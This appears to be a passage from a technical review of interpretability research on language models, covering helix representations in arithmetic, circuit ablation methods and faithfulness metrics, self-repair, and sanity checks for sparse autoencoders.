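To test the helix, they ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at a′ with the helix's approximation for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of a + b. They made the same replacement with the real activation for a, and with three alternatives to the helix: the first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the effect of each in GPT-J as a share of the effect of the real activation, at the best layer for each method.

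| Task | Helix | Nine principal components | Circles | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 73% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% | 88% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 78% | 83% |
| 1.5 × a | 66% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 102% | 114% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix does better than the nine principal components, even though no other nine directions capture more variance. The directions with the most variance are therefore not the most useful ones for this task. The helix still leaves about 14% of the effect unexplained.

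For three other tasks, the principal components do better than the helix. To solve x − a = 0, the model only has to repeat the number, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. The model must therefore use something about numbers that the helix lacks. When the task is to compute a modulo 2, the helix raises the right answer more than the real activation does, so it omits something that lowers the right answer.

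Two checks by Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the flexibility of nine functions does not by itself explain the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions hurt the model about as much as removing the whole activation, which supports the claim that the directions are necessary. Removing nine other directions for comparison would make that support stronger.

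They also found a close fit that fails at addition. A straight line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers by adding positions on this line, fewer than 20% of sums with answers below 100 came out right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. An R² of 0.997 on the numbers 0 to 99 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6, while getting the right whole number requires an error below 0.5.

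### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into logits. At some layers, nine functions of a + b reproduce the effect of the last position's activation better than 27 principal components do.

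This shows that the model represents the answer as a helix. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because a lookup table that stored its answers in the same format would give the same result. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs multiply waves, as in the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that step. They mention the pizza algorithm as a sign that the possible methods vary widely.

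They also measured how much of the computation their description covers. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the other neurons were set to their average values. The researchers then replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. The neurons achieved roughly 75% of the performance they had with their real inputs, so the fit leaves about a quarter of that performance unexplained. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b was less effective than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional methods.

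GPT-J's mistakes fit the account better. Of its wrong numerical answers, 74% are off by exactly 10. Forgetting to carry a digit would also produce such errors, but they were no more common when the sum required carrying. A strong wave of period 10 in the logits would explain them, because it also favours the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer. Zhou and colleagues also found that 93% of GPT-J's errors on their sums were multiples of 10.

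### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give a different explanation for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that these models add using many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it, rather than using a single method. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Another pattern that applies is the even first number.

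In Llama3-8B, a circuit of MLP layers and a few attention heads preserved 96% of the right answer's score, where 0% is the score with every component replaced by its average and 100% is the full model's score. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the score high. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule. They counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the rule covers, so the two sets of prompts could still differ considerably.

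They then removed all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95% on prompts that the rule covers, and by less on other prompts. In a second test, they chose neurons separately for each prompt, based on the rules that apply to it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training.

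The comparison sets contain the same number of neurons but probably differ in how much they affect the answer. The matching procedure considers how much a neuron promotes the right answer, so the neurons it chooses for a prompt are likely to be those that contribute most to that answer. Removing them would hurt the model's performance whether they implemented separate rules or parts of one algorithm.

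The rules also do little to predict when the model will fail. On average, prompts that Llama3-8B answered incorrectly had more matching neurons than prompts it answered correctly. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was only slightly lower for the incorrect answers.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with period 10, which peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 8. The input is 0.81 for sums that end in 7 or 9, and at most 0.31 for all others. If the neuron switches on only above 0.9, it responds exactly when the sum ends in 8. Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as taking its input from the helix, while Nikankin and colleagues could describe it as following a rule about the last digit. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets connect waves to groups of numbers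 in the same way.

The two accounts conflict more directly over which layers find the last digit. Zhou and colleagues assign this mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the MLPs compute the sum and that most of the important heads only carry a and b to the last position. The conflict may partly reflect the models studied, which differ, and Zhou and colleagues' model had extra training on addition. But the two methods could also give different results on the same model. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five late heads in GPT-J that take the helix for a + b from earlier MLPs and pass it to the logits. Zhou and colleagues' method would count the short waves from such heads as attention's contribution, even though the MLPs had computed them.

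The accounts differ most on how the model gets from a and b to a + b. Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only one part of a more complex mechanism, and they mainly analyze a Llama model, the family in which the evidence for the a + b helix was weakest. One could test the clock account by giving the neurons in GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 only the waves for a and b, with everything else set to its average, and checking whether the helix for a + b still appears. The waves would be sufficient for that step if it did; otherwise, the step must depend on something else, which could include the narrower patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

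## Circuits in language models and the effects of ablation

Most claims about circuits in language models rest on a test in which researchers keep the circuit's components, replace the others, and compare the output with that of the intact model. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, scored their addition circuit by replacing every component outside it with that component's average value.

Nanda and colleagues deleted Fourier modes from their transformer's logits after the network had finished computing. In a circuit test, however, the circuit's components compute with the replacement values. Their activations may then differ from those in any ordinary run, so the result depends on the replacement values as well as on the circuit.

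### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose an attention head outputs 11 when the right answer is A and 9 when it is B, and the two answers are equally common. A later layer subtracts 10 and multiplies the result by 4, which gives the logit of A minus the logit of B, so the right answer's logit is always 4 higher. The table shows what happens if we replace the head's output with zero, with its mean, or with its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling).

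| Replacement | Head's output | Lead of the right answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 or 9 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Zero | 0 | 40 or −40 | 20 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resample | 11 or 9, at random | 4 or −4 | 2.02 |

All three replacements remove the information about the answer. After mean ablation, the loss is what the model would get by giving A and B equal probability. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that the later layer relies on, so it greatly overstates how much the head contributes to choosing between A and B. Resampling keeps the constant but half the time supplies a strong signal for the wrong answer.

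Mean ablation can also be misleading. If an output is +1 or −1 equally often and the next layer squares it, the sign has no effect. Mean ablation replaces the output with 0, a value the output never takes, so the square becomes 0 instead of 1 and the sign wrongly appears to matter. Resampling replaces the output with +1 or −1, so the square correctly stays at 1.

Li and Janson (2024) propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant gives the lowest average loss. That constant is 10 in the first example, the same as the mean, and +1 or −1 in the second, where the ablation does no damage. But a researcher who replaces everything outside a circuit has to fit many constants, and these could make up for something the circuit lacks.

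### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average lead of 3.56.

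Their explanation has three steps.

1. Some heads detect that John has appeared before. They act at his second mention and record the position of the first.
2. Other heads, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to John.
3. The name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

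The full circuit has 26 heads, including two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model is wrong by making it less confident.

"Interpretability in the Wild" uses mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. An average over ordinary task sentences would have kept whatever those sentences have in common, including the repetition of one name. The paper therefore averages over sentences with three different names, separately for each of its 15 sentence templates. The ablated heads still carry grammatical information, but they no longer indicate which name is repeated.

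The tests of the circuit left all the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all those after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit is therefore a set of attention heads that relies on the MLPs but doesn't explain their role.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the average lead of the right name in the full model and F(C) is its average lead when all heads outside the circuit are ablated. The difference is 0.46, and the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's lead.

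A faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses. In the p = 7 network with three equal frequencies, frequency 1 alone gives every right answer. If we now remove frequency 1 from both the circuit and the network, the circuit has nothing left, while the network still answers correctly. Completeness requires the two to stay similar under such removals. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

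$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small.

The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The scores were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximise the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the heads in these subsets mostly fit no recognisable pattern.

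Minimality requires every component v in the circuit to matter in at least one situation. There must be some subset K whose removal makes v important, so that

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. In the p = 7 example, removing frequency 1 from a circuit of all three frequencies changes no answers, but removing it after the other two does. All of Wang and colleagues' heads pass a weak version of this test, in which each has to change the lead by at least 1% of its original value.

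They also tested a simpler circuit without the negative name movers or the backup heads described below. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the larger one. But tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The head-by-head search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

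### Backup heads

The three name movers are the heads that most directly raise the right name's logit. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the right name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the right name instead. A researcher who judged importance by ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had produced the backups. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

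One study compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is resampled and later layers respond to the change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

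This restoration has two sources, and they say different things about the component. Suppose it adds 1 to a logit.

| | Component adds | Later layer adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, component ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Erasure, intact | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure, component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating a component leaves the output unchanged if the component has a backup, meaning another part that takes over only after the ablation. The intact model still gets its answer from the original component. The output also stays the same under erasure, where a later layer cancels the component's contribution even in an ordinary run, so the component has no net effect on the logit. McGrath and colleagues found both. After ablation, another attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the logit lowered it less.

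### Repair by normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the right word's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers across several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

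Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before computing logits, the model divides its final activations by a scale S that is proportional to their size. Ablating a head usually makes these activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If the head is in the last layer, with nothing after it but this step, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

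where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. For a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda compared the three kinds of ablation on one head in Pythia-160M, using the words where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale shrank on 91% of these words under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping to raise it. That head was in the last layer, so only the normalisation could have caused the increase. Averaged over many heads, this effect restored about 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda regard the figure as a rough indication.

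They also found that a few neurons in the last MLP often do much of the remaining repair by erasing less. These neurons differ between prompts. For one particular head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the words they examined.

Self-repair interferes less with finding a circuit than with measuring the effects of its components. Repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important component tends to stand out even if ablation understates its effect. But near the cutoff for inclusion, a component may be left out because the model compensates well for its loss, while a less important one is kept. To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the normalisation scale fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

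They also doubt that the backup heads exist to repair damage, because on other text these heads move names even when nothing has been ablated. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with later heads acting only if earlier ones haven't done it.

### Cancellation without ablation

In many models, one layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the activations. Independent additions would have a similarity near zero. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If both additions are the same size, −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added. Layers further apart did not oppose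 each other on average.

The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had begun to appear by 21%. It also adapts to interventions. When Patrawala and colleagues altered a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

Ablating a layer therefore removes its contribution and also changes the correction that normally follows. Some apparent repair after an ablation may be this correction failing to occur. GPT-2 is one of the two model families without this pattern, so the pattern does not explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

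### How the score changes with the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make when testing a circuit, including what value to substitute, whether to replace a component's whole output or only its connection to one later component, and whether to do so at every word. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

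They then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they replaced values at every word position than when they replaced only those at positions outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues, who reported a score of 87%, describe their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions. The test that best matches this description gives a median score well over 100%.

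A score above 100% means that the ablated model favours the right name more strongly than the intact model does. The ablated components may have been reducing the right name's lead, as the negative name movers do, or the replacement values may have increased it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case, in which a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m scores 3.48 on a scale where the full model scores 1. As the researchers added more components to the circuit, the score moved unevenly towards 1.

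The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Averaging the leads first gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first, which gives the lower figure for their circuit too. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single sentences. A good average can therefore combine sentences on which the circuit's lead far exceeds the model's with others on which it falls well short.

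Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, and they do not recommend a single correct test. Mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so it tests the choice between names. Zero ablation removes this information, so a circuit that passes must also include whatever makes the model produce a name. A researcher who reports a percentage without describing the ablation hasn't specified which claim they tested.

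### Testing what a component passes on

An explanation usually includes more than a list of components. Wang and colleagues claim that the heads in the first step pass on the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. To check this, they replaced these heads' output with values from other sentences. The effect was at least 88% of the effect of replacing the S-inhibition heads' output when the position signal differed, but less than 8% when the other sentence had a different repeated name in the same position. This is much more specific evidence than showing that the heads are necessary.

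Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the same idea to a whole explanation. Wherever the explanation implies that a difference between two inputs should not matter, the researcher swaps in an activation from the other input. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should persist under all the swaps at once. The method treats each path from input to output separately, so a component can receive one value along one path and a different value along another. As Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical.

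Researchers can also replace a single direction in a component's activations, a method called subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that this seemingly more precise method can change the output through a dormant pathway, one that is inactive in ordinary runs.

One example is a three-neuron network that takes +1 or −1 as input. Neuron 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is always 0. Neuron 3 also copies the input, and the output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2. In ordinary runs, the output therefore comes entirely from neuron 3.

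We can run the network on −1 and patch in the value from +1 along the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally. Neuron 1 is 2 higher on +1 than on −1, and neuron 2 is the same on both. The patch splits this difference evenly, raising each neuron by 1. The output becomes −1 + 2 = +1, which is what the network gives for the input +1. Neither neuron normally plays any part in producing the answer, but the patch makes this direction appear to store it.

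Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' definition. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, some of which have little effect on later layers, and a direction that captures the variable will include them. A more informative test is therefore to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patch again. In the example, this leaves only neuron 2, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch no longer has any effect.

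Researchers can also test a circuit without ablation by using it to predict the model's behavior. Since the indirect-object circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject's name again. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

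### Higher scores for worse circuits

Automatic circuit-search methods use faithfulness scores to decide what to keep, so they depend on those scores ranking circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of equal size. They used four tasks in ordinary language models: identifying indirect objects, completing a year with a later one (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms. They also used ten small models from InterpBench, a benchmark of networks with known circuits.

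Each circuit has two scores. The faithfulness score uses the KL divergence to measure how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the intact model's on 100 prompts. The behaviour score is the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, even if that answer is wrong. For Greater-Than, it is instead the share of the circuit's answers that are correct. The behaviour score was always computed under resampling, and the faithfulness score under all three kinds of ablation. A pair of circuits is called misranked when the one with the better behaviour score has the lower faithfulness.

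The first set of circuits was made by replacing components of a published circuit with others, without any search. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among these edited circuits.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

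For Greater-Than under zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the higher score is no better than chance. When this choice is wrong, the chosen circuit's behaviour is worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

Next, they ran four search methods 30 times on each task. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge-SP uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. The table covers pairs found by the same method on the four language-model tasks.

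| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero | Average loss of behaviour in misranked pairs (resample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Changing the formula for faithfulness made little difference. Under resampling, the overall rate was 18.0% with the KL divergence, 16.4% with a difference in logits and 17.6% with a difference in probabilities.

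Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The replacements change the inputs to the circuit's components, and a circuit may score well because it works on these artificial inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour differed by at least half a point and the misranking appeared on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their original values. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the missing inputs to a single component.

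### What the misrankings measure

Under resampling, both scores come from circuits running in the same kind of altered context, so the results are weaker evidence for context distortion than they look. The scores differ in the prompts they use and in what they measure.

Suppose the model gives Mary a probability of 0.55 and John 0.45. Circuit A gives Mary 0.48, and circuit B gives her 0.95. A's probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence of 0.01 compared with 0.69 for B, but only B favors Mary, as the model does. Geng and colleagues would call B the better circuit, although A could well be the better account of how the model weighs the two names. They acknowledge that KL divergence and matching the model's answer need not agree as measures of a circuit.

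The differences in behaviour are also small. With 100 test prompts, an average loss of one or two points corresponds to one or two prompts, so some misranked pairs may be close to ties. Among the edited language-model circuits, only 12% of misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least five points, compared with 65% under zero ablation.

The higher rates for mean and zero ablation show more clearly that the choice of replacement matters, because the ranking changes while the circuits and their behaviour scores stay the same. But they do not establish that resampling is the best test, because the behaviour score itself uses resampling, which favours a faithfulness score that does the same. If Geng and colleagues had measured behaviour under zero ablation, zero ablation might have had the lowest rate.

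The restoration experiment shows that the ranking depends on the replaced signals, including in 49 of the 50 pairs that resampling had misranked. However, the figure of 96 is the success rate of a search in which the researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and counted a success if any set worked on both groups of prompts. Some rankings may be so close that many small changes would reverse them, so it would be useful to measure how often the same search can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues note that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so they do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

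### Models with known circuits

Tracr compiles a written program into a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm exactly and can compare a proposed circuit with the real one. Even in these models, Miller and colleagues found that the right circuit depends on the ablation. In one Tracr model, which computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x", a connection carries only information about each character's position. The connection appears necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but unnecessary under resampling, which leaves it unchanged because positions are the same for every input.

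An earlier study tested three search methods against the circuit defined by zero ablation, although the methods used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues tested the methods against the circuit defined by resampling and adapted two of them to work on individual connections. With these changes, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

InterpBench provides the strongest evidence in Geng and colleagues' study that a score can rank circuits wrongly. On one of its tasks, the known circuit scored lower than an edited one under zero ablation in 72% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the edited circuits matched the model's answers less often than the known circuit did, by an average of 61 percentage points. Near-ties or the choice of metric are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

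Putting a known circuit into a form that can be tested also takes some judgement. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, whereas Geng and colleagues test circuits by keeping or replacing individual connections. For one model, the published diagram corresponds to 30 connections, but keeping only these would have left out some of the components' contributions, so the researchers had to keep 587 connections to reproduce the original circuit's output.

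The known circuits matched their models' answers on 97% to 100% of prompts. Circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG did at least as well on average in all ten models. A test of behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the known circuit from the others, even when the test works as intended. The two kinds of circuit may still share their essential parts, since a circuit padded to 587 connections probably includes many that have no effect.

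In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests for three criteria: the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and the circuit contains no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had built into a model met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

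## Learned features, replacement models and parameter components

The heads, neurons and connections in these circuits are parts of the network's design, and they can be hard to use in an explanation because a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction in its activations and letting the directions overlap. Researchers therefore train a second network to find these directions by reconstructing the activations, so good reconstruction is both the training goal and the evidence for the directions it finds.

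### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector x into a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction for one feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

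$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which is used in place of the number of active features because that number is harder to optimise directly. This second term makes the SAE underestimate a feature even when it has learned exactly the right direction. If x has size s along a single feature's unit-length direction, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. Some newer designs limit the number of active features instead. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations.

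The dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 values. On average, between 80 and 320 of those features were active.

Reconstruction error measures how far x̂ is from x. To see how much the error matters to the model, researchers insert x̂ in place of x, run the remaining layers, and measure the loss on the next word. *VASAE* (2026) scores the result as

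$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{CE_{\text{SAE}}-CE_{\text{original}}}{CE_{0}-CE_{\text{original}}},$$

where CE is the average loss and CE₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activations. Zeros can wreck a model, which makes high scores easy to get. If the original loss is 3, the loss with zeros is 12 and the loss with reconstructions is 3.18, the score is 98%. But an increase of 0.18 means the model typically gives the right word about 16% less probability. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction errors can cost as much performance as using a model with only 10% of the pretraining compute.

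### What the reconstruction leaves out

In 2024, Gurnee reported that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model needs. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found the same gap when the random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. The gap mostly shrank when the random errors instead followed the pattern of variation in real activations. In layer 6 it almost disappeared, but other layers differed considerably.

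Suppose activations vary along only a tenth of all directions, and later layers respond only to those directions. On average, a tenth of a random error's squared size lies along them. An SAE's error lies mostly along them, because both the activation x and its reconstruction x̂ do, so it has a larger effect than a random error of the same size, even if it is otherwise unsystematic. Much of the gap Gurnee found between SAE errors and random errors may therefore have arisen because the random errors were unusually harmless.

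*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions behave much like real activations. It moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the model's response changed fastest. The average step was 41.1 for real activations, 41.5 for their reconstructions and 52.5 for random targets. But the test measures how abruptly the model responds, so a reconstruction could pass it while missing information needed for a particular answer.

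The residual also has some structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAEs of different sizes on one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The size of a small SAE's error on each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by a single constant, predicted the size of a larger SAE's error well. Larger and smaller SAEs therefore have large errors on the same tokens. This doesn't show what the errors contain, since some tokens may simply have larger activations, which would give them larger errors in every SAE.

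### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the same number of features as the data and the same average number active.

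When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth SAE, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

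Given the feature frequencies in this second experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly every feature. The most common 43% account for almost 99%. The TopK SAE found most of what was active, but it explained no more of the variance than the other three SAEs, which found far less.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three restricted versions.

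- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at random values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 features active on average. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single feature. Editing tests whether changing the features for "Paris" can make the model output Japan as the city's country while still outputting French as its language.

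| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and then predict, from the descriptions, which texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so good scores on these measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

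No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure, so "match" is too strong a word for this table. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder does best at probing and the soft-frozen decoder does best at editing. Across three models or layers and three training seeds, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds, a gap that isn't significant may still be real.

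The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to the second. Training can therefore determine 36% of each vector's squared length, and the encoder is trained as usual. The fully frozen decoder, a stricter baseline, explains much less of the variance, but its probing score of 0.69 does support the warning about probing. With over 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to track a concept by chance.

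The editing score can also be uninformative when no edit does clearly better than leaving the model alone. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the frozen versions scored 0.49 to 0.51, so the similarity between their scores is only weak evidence about the features.

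### Autoencoders on random transformers

One can also randomise the model an SAE is trained on, instead of restricting the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they used the random weights the models had before training, and in others they used new random weights of the same scale as the trained ones. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise that gave the same word a different embedding each time.

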